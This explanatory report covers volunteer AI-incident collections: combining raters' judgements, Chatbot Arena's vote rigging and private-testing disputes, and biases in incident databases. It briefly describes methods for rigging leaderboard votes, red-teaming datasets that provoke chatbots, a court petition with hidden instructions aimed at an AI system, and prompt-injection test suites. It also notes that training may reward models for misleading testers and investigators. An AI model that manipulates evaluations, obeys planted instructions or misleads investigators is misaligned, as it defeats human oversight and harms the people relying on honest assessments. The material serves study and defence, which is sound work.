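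AI tools might improve reports before they enter the queue. In *More than a Judge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 people who report faults in ordinary software. An AI system checked their reports for missing conditions, steps and expected results, compared their tests with a list of what the software was supposed to do, and gave the testers feedback on what to add. The testers worked on three applications and were split into two groups of ten, which got their first feedback at different stages.

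| Scores out of 100 | Before feedback | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, quality of writing | 82.8 | 91.5 |
| Group A, share of functions covered | 75.4 | 96.3 |
| Group B, quality of writing | 79.0 | 89.4 |
| Group B, share of functions covered | 93.4 | 99.4 |

These gains are large, but the same AI system gave the advice and awarded the scores, so testers who followed its advice would naturally score higher. No group revised its reports without feedback, so some of the improvement may also have come from having a second try. In the system's favour, an earlier study found that its scores agreed with the average ratings of six experts at 0.70–0.82 for writing and 0.89–0.97 for coverage, on a version of kappa that treats near misses as smaller disagreements.

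Group A then reported on an application for which neither group had yet received feedback. Its first attempts scored 87.5 for writing, compared with 79.0 for Group B's. Excluding one Group B tester who scored 41 would raise that group's average to 83.2 and cut the gap by about half. Wang and colleagues recalculated the coverage scores without an unusually weak tester in Group A, but did not do the same for writing in Group B. The remaining difference favours the testers who had already received feedback, though with so few people it could easily be chance.

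The testers also had training. All 17 who answered a questionnaire had taken courses in software testing. They could rerun the application and knew what it was meant to do, while someone reporting an AI failure may be describing a conversation they can't repeat. The coverage score has no obvious equivalent for such a report.

An AI assistant could help by pointing out that a report has no date or doesn't explain what happened afterwards. It should ask for the missing fact without suggesting an answer, and the project should keep the reporter's original words. A false report can be clear and complete, so reviewers should never treat better writing as evidence that the event happened. To test whether the assistant helps, organisers could offer it to a random half of reporters. Reviewers would then check the reports from both halves against the available evidence, without knowing which half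 each report came from.

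## Combining several ratings of the same item

When two reviewers disagree about a report, the project has to record a result. It can count votes, give more weight to the more accurate reviewers, ask a third person to decide, or publish the disagreement. The best choice depends on why the reviewers disagreed.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose each volunteer is right 75% of the time about whether a report describes a real incident, and their mistakes are unrelated. If p is that accuracy, the chance that at least two out of three volunteers are right is

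p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

or about 84%. With five volunteers, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Going from one volunteer to three adds nine percentage points, and going from three to five adds only five more, so a small project will usually gain more by having three people code every report than by having five people code some of them.

This calculation fails when volunteers make the same mistakes. Suppose they still average 75%, but one report in five falls under a badly written rule that misleads everybody, and each volunteer is right about 94% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of three volunteers is then right about 79% of the time, and adding more volunteers can't raise that above 80%. The volunteers will agree unanimously on the wrong code for every report under the bad rule, so those codes will look among the most certain in the database.

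A shared background can have the same effect, because everyone on a team may miss the same insult. If each person is right only 40% of the time on some type of report, adding people makes the majority vote less accurate. It is right 35% of the time with three people and 32% with five.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked people in the United States to judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After the researchers removed careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, but the majority still disagreed with the safety experts' label on 34% of conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would be split more evenly, so the two groups were probably applying different standards. The crowd was not necessarily wrong, since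 the experts also write guidelines for raters and may have been stricter because they had the company's policy in mind.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

A simple count wastes information when one person is much more accurate than the others. Suppose a coder who is right 90% of the time calls a report an incident, and two coders who are each right 65% of the time disagree. If incidents and other reports are equally common, the odds in favour of the first coder are

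(0.90 / 0.10) : (0.65 / 0.35)² = 9 : 3.45

which is a probability of about 72%. It would take four of the less accurate coders to outvote this one. But if only one report in ten is a real incident, the probability that the first coder is right drops to about 22%, because a "yes" is then much more likely to be a false alarm.

Organisers can estimate each coder's accuracy from control items. Alternatively, they can estimate it from the votes alone, using a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. According to *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), many researchers still treated it as the baseline for newer methods. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to decide how bored or confused people looked in video clips, sets out four steps:

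1. Estimate the right answer to each item from everyone's votes.
2. Compare each rater with those answers to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures barely change.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third volunteer, Chloe, code 100 reports as "incident" or "not an incident". All three agree on 60. Ana disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben on 10 and Chloe on 25. The starting answers come from a majority vote. Measured against those answers, Ana is 95% accurate, Ben 90% and Chloe 75%.

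| | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Chloe's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when she stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95% | 90% | 75% | 41% |
| After one repeat | 95% | 89% | 72% | 49% |
| When the figures settle | 98% | 86% | 71% | 79% |

On the five reports where Ana disagrees with both Ben and Chloe, the odds at first favour Ben and Chloe by 27 to 19, which gives Ana a 41% chance of being right. The majority vote gave her no credit for these reports, so her estimated accuracy now rises slightly and theirs falls. Her ratings therefore get more weight in the next round. The method eventually overturns the majority on all five reports, although nobody has reread them.

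The example assumes that incidents and other reports are equally common and that each person has a single accuracy. The full method, which *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) sets out, also estimates how common each category is and gives each rater a table of error rates. Ben might miss a third of real incidents but almost never raise a false alarm, in which case his "yes" should count for more than his "no". For a yes/no question, step 3 becomes

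P(yes) = πY / (πY + (1 − π)N)

where π is the estimated share of items whose right answer is yes. Y is the chance of getting exactly these votes if the right answer is yes, which is each rater's chance of voting as they did, multiplied together. N is the same chance if the right answer is no.

Multiplying the chances together assumes that raters make mistakes independently, that each item has one right answer, and that each rater is equally accurate on easy and hard items of the same kind. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate becomes exponentially small when assumptions like these hold, but they rarely hold exactly for AI failures.

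*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine two language models' classifications of how programmers had used AI. The researchers assumed that the models made independent mistakes, which is doubtful if the models learned from similar text. Disagreements between two raters also cannot show which one is more accurate. The researchers therefore started the estimates from 400 labels that people had assigned. A volunteer project could use its control items in the same way.

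The method can also underestimate the accuracy of a minority who consistently disagree with the other raters. Suppose ten people rate chatbot answers, and three of them recognise a coded insult that the other seven miss. The three will keep voting "unsafe" when the seven vote "safe", and the method might estimate that the three are 80% accurate and the seven 95%. If all three and only two of the others later rate another answer containing the insult, a majority vote would call it unsafe, but the weighted vote would give "safe" an 85% probability.

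Before using the weights, organisers should therefore check whether several raters made the same supposed errors, as they would check for shared wrong answers on a certification test.

### Mistakes and sincere disagreement

Aroyo and colleagues recorded how long each rater took, and excluded 19 of the original 123 for signs of carelessness such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This was sensible, but it changed whose opinions the data contained. The filter removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. The excluded raters may all have been careless, but a project should publish such a breakdown in case its test for carelessness disproportionately excludes a particular group.

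The remaining raters disagreed a great deal, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet separate sincere differences from disagreement caused by mistakes, badly designed questions or confusing conversations. Which group agreed most also depended on the measure. Latine raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement, but white raters had the highest share of people who chose the most popular answer.

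Another easy test is to show raters some of the same items again a few weeks later. Someone who changes their answer half the time is probably guessing, but someone who gives the same unpopular answer both times probably means it. Asking raters for their reasons also helps, as it does when piloting a coding manual.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked raters to explain their ratings. Participants at Google DeepMind tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules, and produced 8,360 conversations. When they were trying to get hateful or stereotyped content about a particular group, two people from that group usually rated the result. Medical professionals rated the conversations that tested medical rules. Each rater chose one of four ratings, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken".

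If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator with the same kind of background read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings and found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. But "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are opposite verdicts only one step apart, so those disagreements never reached an arbitrator. A project that needs a yes or no should send every pair of opposite verdicts to a third person.

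In *STAR*, matching raters to the group concerned made some difference, though it is unclear how much. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases. The paper puts the rate for outsiders at 30% in its text but 39% in its table. The table also gives outsiders a rate of 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, which cannot combine to make 39%, so the real gap between members and outsiders is probably nearer 4 points than 15. The gap was clear only for hate speech, where members flagged 50% of conversations and outsiders 41%. Most conversations went to only one of the two groups, so the groups were partly judging different material. Comparing them on the 17% of conversations that both rated would be fairer.

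Members also objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge something hateful the user had written. A project that used only one group would miss some of what the other noticed.

Some of the disagreement arose from how raters read the instructions, rather than from their backgrounds. They differed on how to apply the instructions when harmful stereotypes appeared in a fictional story, or when the user had tricked the chatbot into its answer. The remedy is a clearer rule. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) argued from their interviews that people who build red-teaming datasets partly define harm through their choice of prompts, categories and measures. If this is right, organisers who want a group's judgement should involve its members in writing the questions, because even a well-matched rater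 cannot report a harm that the form leaves out.

### One answer or the whole distribution

Researchers disagree about what to publish when raters still differ. Aroyo and colleagues published every vote, with each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. They describe differences between raters as diversity and do not assume they should be removed. Their strongest argument is that a single label hides the size of the minority. An answer that 2 of 104 raters called unsafe gets the same "safe" label as one that 50 called unsafe.

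Weidinger and colleagues accept that disagreement carries information, but argue that red teaming has to end in a clear safety recommendation. A developer must either release a model or hold it back, and can't tell which to do from a table of votes. If the project makes no recommendation, readers will apply their own rule, probably a majority vote, and the minority view will be overruled anyway.

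Estimating a distribution of opinion also takes many more ratings than most projects collect. Aroyo and colleagues note that projects usually have three to five raters per conversation. If 30% of the public would call an answer unsafe, three randomly chosen raters have a 34% chance of producing no "unsafe" votes and a 22% chance of producing a majority for "unsafe". With 104 raters, the estimate would usually be within about nine points of the true share. Publishing one "unsafe" vote out of three as "33% unsafe" would overstate the precision of the estimate.

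Most projects can publish both the votes and a verdict, as long as they write down the rule for turning votes into a verdict before rating starts. For instance, a project might recommend changes whenever a third of raters from the affected group call an answer unsafe. Readers who dislike the rule could then apply another one to the same votes. A single answer is enough for a matter of fact, such as the date of a crash, because disagreement among raters doesn't make the date a matter of opinion.

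*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for raters' demographics and uses DICES as an example. But in a small volunteer project, a rater's age group and ethnicity may be enough to identify them, so organisers may have to publish only totals for broad groups.

### Open voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena lets anyone rate AI systems without training, a test or a coding manual. The website opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then shows the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it would be hard to get so many people to apply the same scoring guide.

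The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for the strength of each opponent. On the scale that Arena borrows from chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a and b are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each, which was too few to judge most voters by their past votes. To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model. The students did not know which model was which, and they spent three to five minutes checking facts in each battle.

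| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call this high agreement. They attribute most of the gap between the crowd and the experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. There was hardly any gap in the second comparison.

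The agreement rates are less impressive after allowing for chance. The crowd preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the first expert did so 89% of the time. Two people who chose at those rates without reading the responses would agree about 75% of the time, slightly more often than the crowd and this expert did. This rough calculation ignores ties, but it suggests that the test was too easy. The test showed that the crowd could identify the stronger model overall, but gave little evidence that an individual vote was right. It would be better to have experts recheck battles between closely matched models, where individual votes matter more.

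A ranking can be reliable despite many careless votes, because random mistakes cancel out over thousands of battles, but a taste shared by most voters does not. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and argued that voters reward answers that look impressive over answers that are correct. Surge sells human data labelling, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Votes cast by coin toss would produce about the same rate of disagreement, so Surge's reviewers must have used very different standards from the graduate students or looked at much harder cases.

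Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers. They state that their study measured helpfulness but not safety, so a high Arena score is not evidence that a model is safe.

### Vote rigging and private testing

Two papers in January 2025 examined how someone could rig the ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the attacker uses software that recognises a model's style to identify which model wrote an anonymous answer, then votes for a favoured model or against its rivals. In simulations, a few thousand votes were enough to move a model up or down the ranking.

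*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that attackers could raise a model's ranking with only hundreds of fake votes if they also voted in battles that did not involve that model. If a close rival loses to some third model, the rival's score falls and the favoured model may overtake it. The researchers tested this by adding fake votes to a copy of about 1.7 million old ones, not to the live site. The defences they tried gave only partial protection. Both papers show that the site was vulnerable, but not that anyone had exploited it. Arena's operators said at the time that they knew of no attempts.

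Chiang and colleagues tried the site's test for unusual voters on 25 normal users and 25 who had entered repetitive or meaningless text. At the stricter setting, it caught 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user. Someone who asks sensible questions and cheats only occasionally would be harder to catch.

A more serious dispute concerned the AI companies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model on the site before it released Llama 4. Companies could choose which version to release, and the other versions' scores stayed private. The researchers disclose that several of them worked for Cohere, a competitor of these companies that had entered its own models.

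Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if all the versions are identical, because one will score higher by chance. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a gain of around 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it would disappear as new votes came in. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the larger figure depended entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation.

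The operators have the better argument about luck. They cite two scores for the same model with margins of error of roughly 18 to 27 points. With margins that wide, the best of ten identical entries would gain about 14 to 21 points by chance, on average. But an 11-point gain is not negligible, since it would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth on the mid-November 2026 leaderboard.

Companies can also gain an advantage by testing versions that really differ and keeping the one voters like best, and collecting more votes will not remove that advantage. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). The unmodified model did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers,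 study claims*. The operators think it is good that companies can find the version people prefer. Willison objected that their first reply had not addressed companies choosing the best-scoring version and hiding the other scores.

The dispute over access to data was partly about what counts as an open model. LMArena rejected a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the battles, and put their share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and models that publish only their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) at 29.7%. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. The two sides still disagreed about whether it was fair to show leading companies' models more often. This matters because companies receive data from their models' battles and can use it to train models for the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask.

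Singh and colleagues found that training on more Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result does not show how human voters would respond. That objection is fair, but a model trained on the site's questions would probably do somewhat better with human voters too.

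### What Arena had changed by 2026

The operators adopted some of the recommendations. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, updated in April), the site publishes a list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A company that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical.

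Singh and colleagues had also asked for a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. Arena accepted neither request, and any company may still test several versions if the site has room, see the results privately, and withdraw the versions. The policy has no section on rigged votes, so readers cannot tell from it how well the site now detects them.

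LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and that it earns money by selling evaluations to AI companies. Some of its customers therefore have models on its public leaderboard. This makes it harder to defend leaving the private scores unpublished, although it does not show that the rankings are biased.

According to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, Arena's main text leaderboard had more than 7.9 million votes by August 2026. Arena had also added a separate measure of factual accuracy that year, which checks the claims in an answer. This is sensible because voters overlook false statements, and more votes from the same people would not fix that.

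The leading models' scores are now so close that their exact order means little. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported in November that Gemini 4 Carbon had entered in first place with 1,526 points. Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon was four points, less than the model's 10-point margin of error.

### When the voters' standards rise

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested whether people judge the same AI model more harshly over time, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

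A change in who voted cannot explain all of this, because the same voters became harsher about the same pairs. The researchers identified voters by internet address, so some "voters" may have been several people. Later newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The increase also remained when the researchers adjusted for the difficulty and subject of the questions, in case voters had started to ask harder ones, although they had only labels for these and could not read the questions.

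Voters' comparisons were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Voters had come to expect better answers, but their judgments of which answer was better had not changed.

Volunteer projects that ask whether an answer is "safe" or "acceptable" could have the same problem. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models as a reference, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A project that already checks for drift by having people re-rate a fixed set of old answers can use the results to make a similar correction. If raters call 20% of new answers unsafe one year and 26% the next, but the share of old answers they call unsafe also rises from 15% to 20%, only about one point of the six-point increase is likely to come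 from the AI systems.

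## What the collected reports can and cannot show

Even if volunteers code every report correctly, a public collection includes only failures that somebody reported. Someone has to notice the failure, attribute it to AI, know where to report it, be willing to report it, and convince an editor to accept the report. Some kinds of failure are far less likely than others to make it through all these steps.

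### How failures drop out

When a robotaxi hits a parked car, witnesses see the damage and usually know that a computer was driving. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool sees only the rejection and can't tell it from losing to a better candidate. In a case Atherton listed in August 2026, hiring tools from Eightfold AI allegedly scored applicants in secret. Even an applicant who suspects the software may never have heard of an incident database, may worry about annoying future employers, and will have little evidence to show an editor.

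The table follows both kinds of failure through the five steps, using invented figures.

| | Robotaxi crashes | Wrongly rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that happen | 100 | 10,000 |
| Someone notices | 100% | 10% |
| That person attributes it to AI | 90% | 20% |
| They know where to report it | 80% | 20% |
| They are willing to report it | 80% | 50% |
| They convince an editor | 90% | 50% |
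| Records in the database | 52 | 10 |

Wrongful rejections are 100 times as common as crashes here, but they produce about a fifth as many records. A better reporting form would help little, because only 2% of the rejected applicants suspect that an AI tool was involved. Requiring employers to tell applicants when AI has assessed them would probably help more.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar series of filters. The failures most likely to pass through them are sudden and dramatic, clearly involve AI, and harm English-speaking people who have resources and complain publicly. Algorithmic bias is less likely to pass, even when the victims sue. Governments may also suppress reports of terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

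### Which countries and companies appear most

In their advice to researchers, Atherton and McGregor write that the AI Incident Database probably contains too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news, and too few that harmed marginalised groups, happened inside private organisations or looked like ordinary administration. Press freedom and access to legal documents also affect which incidents are recorded, so a country with no records may still have had many incidents.

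Most incidents in the database involve American companies' systems, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). This could be because those companies make many of the most widely used systems, because English-speaking journalists watch them closely, or because seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents, but the count alone doesn't show which.

Counts for individual companies have the same problem. In the 1,901 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined, OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. A company with hundreds of millions of users has more opportunities to cause harm, and its failures are more newsworthy. Atherton and McGregor add that a count may be high because the company has a wide range of products or because editors used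 a tag too freely.

Cleaning up the database can also change a company's total. If a company is listed twice and editors merge the listings, its count may jump without any new failure, so researchers should record the date they downloaded the data. They should also be careful with product names, because the 2026 version of a chatbot may have little in common with the 2022 version of the same name.

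### More reports do not always mean more failures

Suppose a project receives 100 reports in one year and 200 in the next, while the number of active reporters grows from 1,000 to 2,500. The number of reports doubles, but reports per reporter fall by a fifth, from 100/1,000 = 0.10 to 200/2,500 = 0.08. These figures don't justify claiming either that AI failures doubled or that they fell by a fifth.

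If the original 1,000 reporters again sent 100 reports, the 1,500 newcomers sent the other 100, or about 0.07 each. The average would then have fallen only because the newcomers reported less often. Organisers can check this by comparing how many reports the same people sent in each year.

The number of reporters measures how many people were looking for failures. To estimate how often AI systems fail, organisers also need to know how much people used them, such as the number of chatbot conversations or robotaxi miles. If reports doubled in a year while use tripled, reports per use would fall by a third. That drop would not prove that the systems had become safer, because people may have become less likely to report each failure.

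*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which combines several sources into an index of AI incidents for insurers, identifies two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest brings in more reports, while failures that have become routine attract less coverage. The researchers suspect that underreporting has the larger effect. They also use AI companies' published misuse figures, which can rise when a company gets better at detecting misuse.

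The OECD, which runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is useful for studying journalism. However, it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI investments while the number of incidents stayed the same.

Delays in reporting make recent years look safer than they were. Between May and July 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database's editors added an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. A count of 2021 incidents made in 2022 would not have included it.

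*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a model that estimates how many late reports are still to come, divides the number of incidents by a measure of use, and adjusts for public attention with Google search data. The first two steps are needed. The adjustment for attention is riskier, because a real increase in harm also makes people search for news about it, so the model could remove part of that increase along with the effect of publicity.

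### Estimating what two collections missed

Researchers can sometimes estimate the number of missing incidents by comparing two collections. Suppose one holds 300 incidents, another holds 200, and 60 appear in both. The first collection contains 60 of the second's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it found 30% of all incidents too, the total is 300/0.30 = 1,000. In general,

N = n₁n₂ / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the collections, and m is the number of incidents they share. Together the two collections hold 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, so this estimate implies that both missed another 560.

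The formula assumes that an incident in one collection is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. This is doubtful for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because both take incidents from news articles, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Suppose 2,000 incidents happened but journalists covered only 1,000 of them. Two collections that sampled the news independently would share about 60 incidents, and the formula would give 1,000, which is the number of incidents in the news and only half the true total.

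If both collections also favour the most famous stories, they will share more than 60 incidents and the estimate will be lower still. The estimate can also be too high. If an analyst recognises only 45 of the 60 shared incidents because the others are listed under different titles or dates, the formula gives 1,333. Collections that specialise in different countries or industries would also overlap less, which would make the estimate too high.

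A better comparison would use a second source that does not depend on the news, such as hospital records. Researchers should also count duplicates before removing them. Jiao and colleagues combined three collections and excluded duplicates, leaving 1,143 incidents from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. These totals cannot be used in the formula because it requires the overlap between collections.

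### Why 25,824 records are not 25,824 events

The register ai-incidents.eu opened in October 2026 with 25,824 records from seven collections. According to the Austrian newspaper Heute, the collections include the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database, MITRE ATLAS, and others that cover misbehaviour by AI models and AI-invented material in court cases. Heute cautions that several records may describe the same event and that not every event has been independently confirmed.

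The Air Canada case has a record in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. If the register imported both records, it would count Moffatt's one overpayment twice. The second record would also not confirm the first, because both depend on the same tribunal ruling. A court filing with invented citations could easily have three records, one in each of those two collections and one in the collection about courts.

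Some records may describe no harm. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, including a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and a story about Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. A forecast is not an incident under Atherton and McGregor's rules. If the register imported nearly everything in the monitor, roughly 70% of the register's records came from this automated collection.

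Counting news reports instead of records would exaggerate the total even more. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found 4,743 reports of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, with 1 to 58 reports per incident.

The register is still useful for finding cases. Every record links to an original source. The operator, City Update, is a Düsseldorf company that develops AI products for businesses. It says it labels whether the information came from a company, an affected person or an independent investigation. City Update could make the headline figure much more informative by also publishing the number of different events and the number that an independent investigator has confirmed.

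### Why companies and governments share little

Companies often have the logs and technical knowledge that public reports lack. When McGregor began the AI Incident Database, he hoped that companies and governments would build a shared network of incident data with it. In June 2026 he wrote that this had not happened the way he had hoped.

His explanation for companies is mainly legal. Someone who sues for damages has to prove that harm occurred, and a company's own written account of the harm could help them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction. Roughly 2,000 other lawsuits had been awaiting the outcome. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which can serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

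Governments already collect reports of computer security flaws, and most people accept that this helps both companies and the public. Collecting evidence of harm meets more political resistance because it could make powerful companies liable for damages. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to authorities only in the most serious or safety-critical cases.

He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He wants governments to start with AI security incidents and expand later. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives that June, as a possible route because it would define kinds of incident and start with voluntary reporting.

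This advice is practical, but following it would leave large gaps in the public record. A company could repair a dangerous chatbot without telling anyone outside what had gone wrong. A security-only system would also miss the Air Canada case, since nobody attacked the chatbot. McGregor's legal explanation is plausible, though companies have other reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting their sales.

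### The case for independent reporting

New York's RAISE Act regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, which it defines by the money and computing power used to train them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, written for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this definition misses many risks from AI agents. They would also consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can control.

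Matias and Zhang's best argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may have nothing to report because it cannot see what such a model does on someone else's computer. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the company that turned the model into an agent and the business that used it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

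They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reporting less burdensome and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. Training may also reward models for misleading testers and investigators, so a volunteer should check an agent's explanation of what it did against logs or other evidence before accepting it.

According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the RAISE Act requires the state to create a reporting mechanism for developers and the public. Each report must include the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the event involved a developer's internal use of a model. Most members of the public could describe what they saw but would not know about internal use. Independent collections would still miss failures that nobody notices or attributes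 to AI.

### Matching the evidence to the use

The first open problem in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* is to decide what incident reports are for, because their purpose determines what information they need to contain.

| Use | Are volunteer reports enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a new kind of failure | Often | Evidence that the event happened and that AI contributed |
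| Writing a test | For the idea, but not the finished test | The system's settings, a way to judge the answer, and ordinary cases for comparison |
| Comparing products | No | The same tests on each product, or usage figures and similar reporting for each |
| Estimating a rate | No | A random sample, or usage figures and an estimate of the share of failures that people report |
| Setting policy | It depends on the policy | Investigated causes, rates or costs, if the policy relies on them |

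A single well-documented case can reveal a new kind of failure. For example, Atherton's August list includes a petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. If the report is accurate, people who build AI tools for courts should prepare for this attack, however rare it is. But a lack of such reports would not have shown that the tools were safe.

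Reports can also show test writers what they have overlooked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures involving AI agents, compares its incidents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent. The registry's incidents cover twelve settings, but the tests cover only three: office assistants (434), web browsers (434) and coding tools (186). Test writers could use reports from the other nine, but they should not copy the registry's proportions, because its largest block of records comes from a single research site. People seldom report safeguards that worked, so only testing can show how often a safeguard succeeds.

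Dividing reports by users is not enough to compare products. Suppose product A has 40 reported failures and 100 million users, while product B has 10 and 10 million. A has 0.4 reports per million users and B has 1.0, so B looks worse. But if, after an earlier scandal, people report half of B's failures and only a tenth of A's, the true rates are 2 failures per million users for B and 4 for A. Nobody usually knows what share of failures people report, so giving both products the same tests is a better way to compare them.

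To estimate how often an AI system fails, organisers should choose cases at random instead of waiting for complaints. A clinic could check 1,000 randomly chosen AI-written notes against recordings of the appointments. If 12 contained a wrong dose, the error rate would be 1.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. A thousand volunteer reports of wrong doses could not provide that figure, because nobody would know how many notes were correct. Volunteer reports could still help the clinic decide which errors to look for.

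Policymakers sometimes need only the general direction of the evidence. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) combines five public sources, including complaints to the FBI, and uses the AI Incident Database only for named examples. It concludes that observed harm is concentrated in sexual images made without consent, scams using cloned voices, and manipulated media that people pass to their peers. It does not find successful large-scale political deepfakes among the main harms. This finding is a good reason to question a policy devoted mainly to political videos, but it doesn't show how much money each problem deserves.

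A policy that requires a particular technical fix needs evidence about what causes failures. People who classified public reports agreed with each other less about causes than about harm. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, public databases are useful for broad trends, but finding causes requires developers' internal data. For this kind of policy, volunteers can identify cases that deserve an official investigation.

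One serious incident can justify a requirement to report others. According to the OECD's monitor, Australia announced an AI regulator in November 2026 after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website in June, and the regulator will require companies to report incidents quickly. One breach cannot show how often such incidents happen. Once companies have to report incidents, the number of reports will probably rise even if AI systems become safer, so figures from before and after the rule are not directly comparable.
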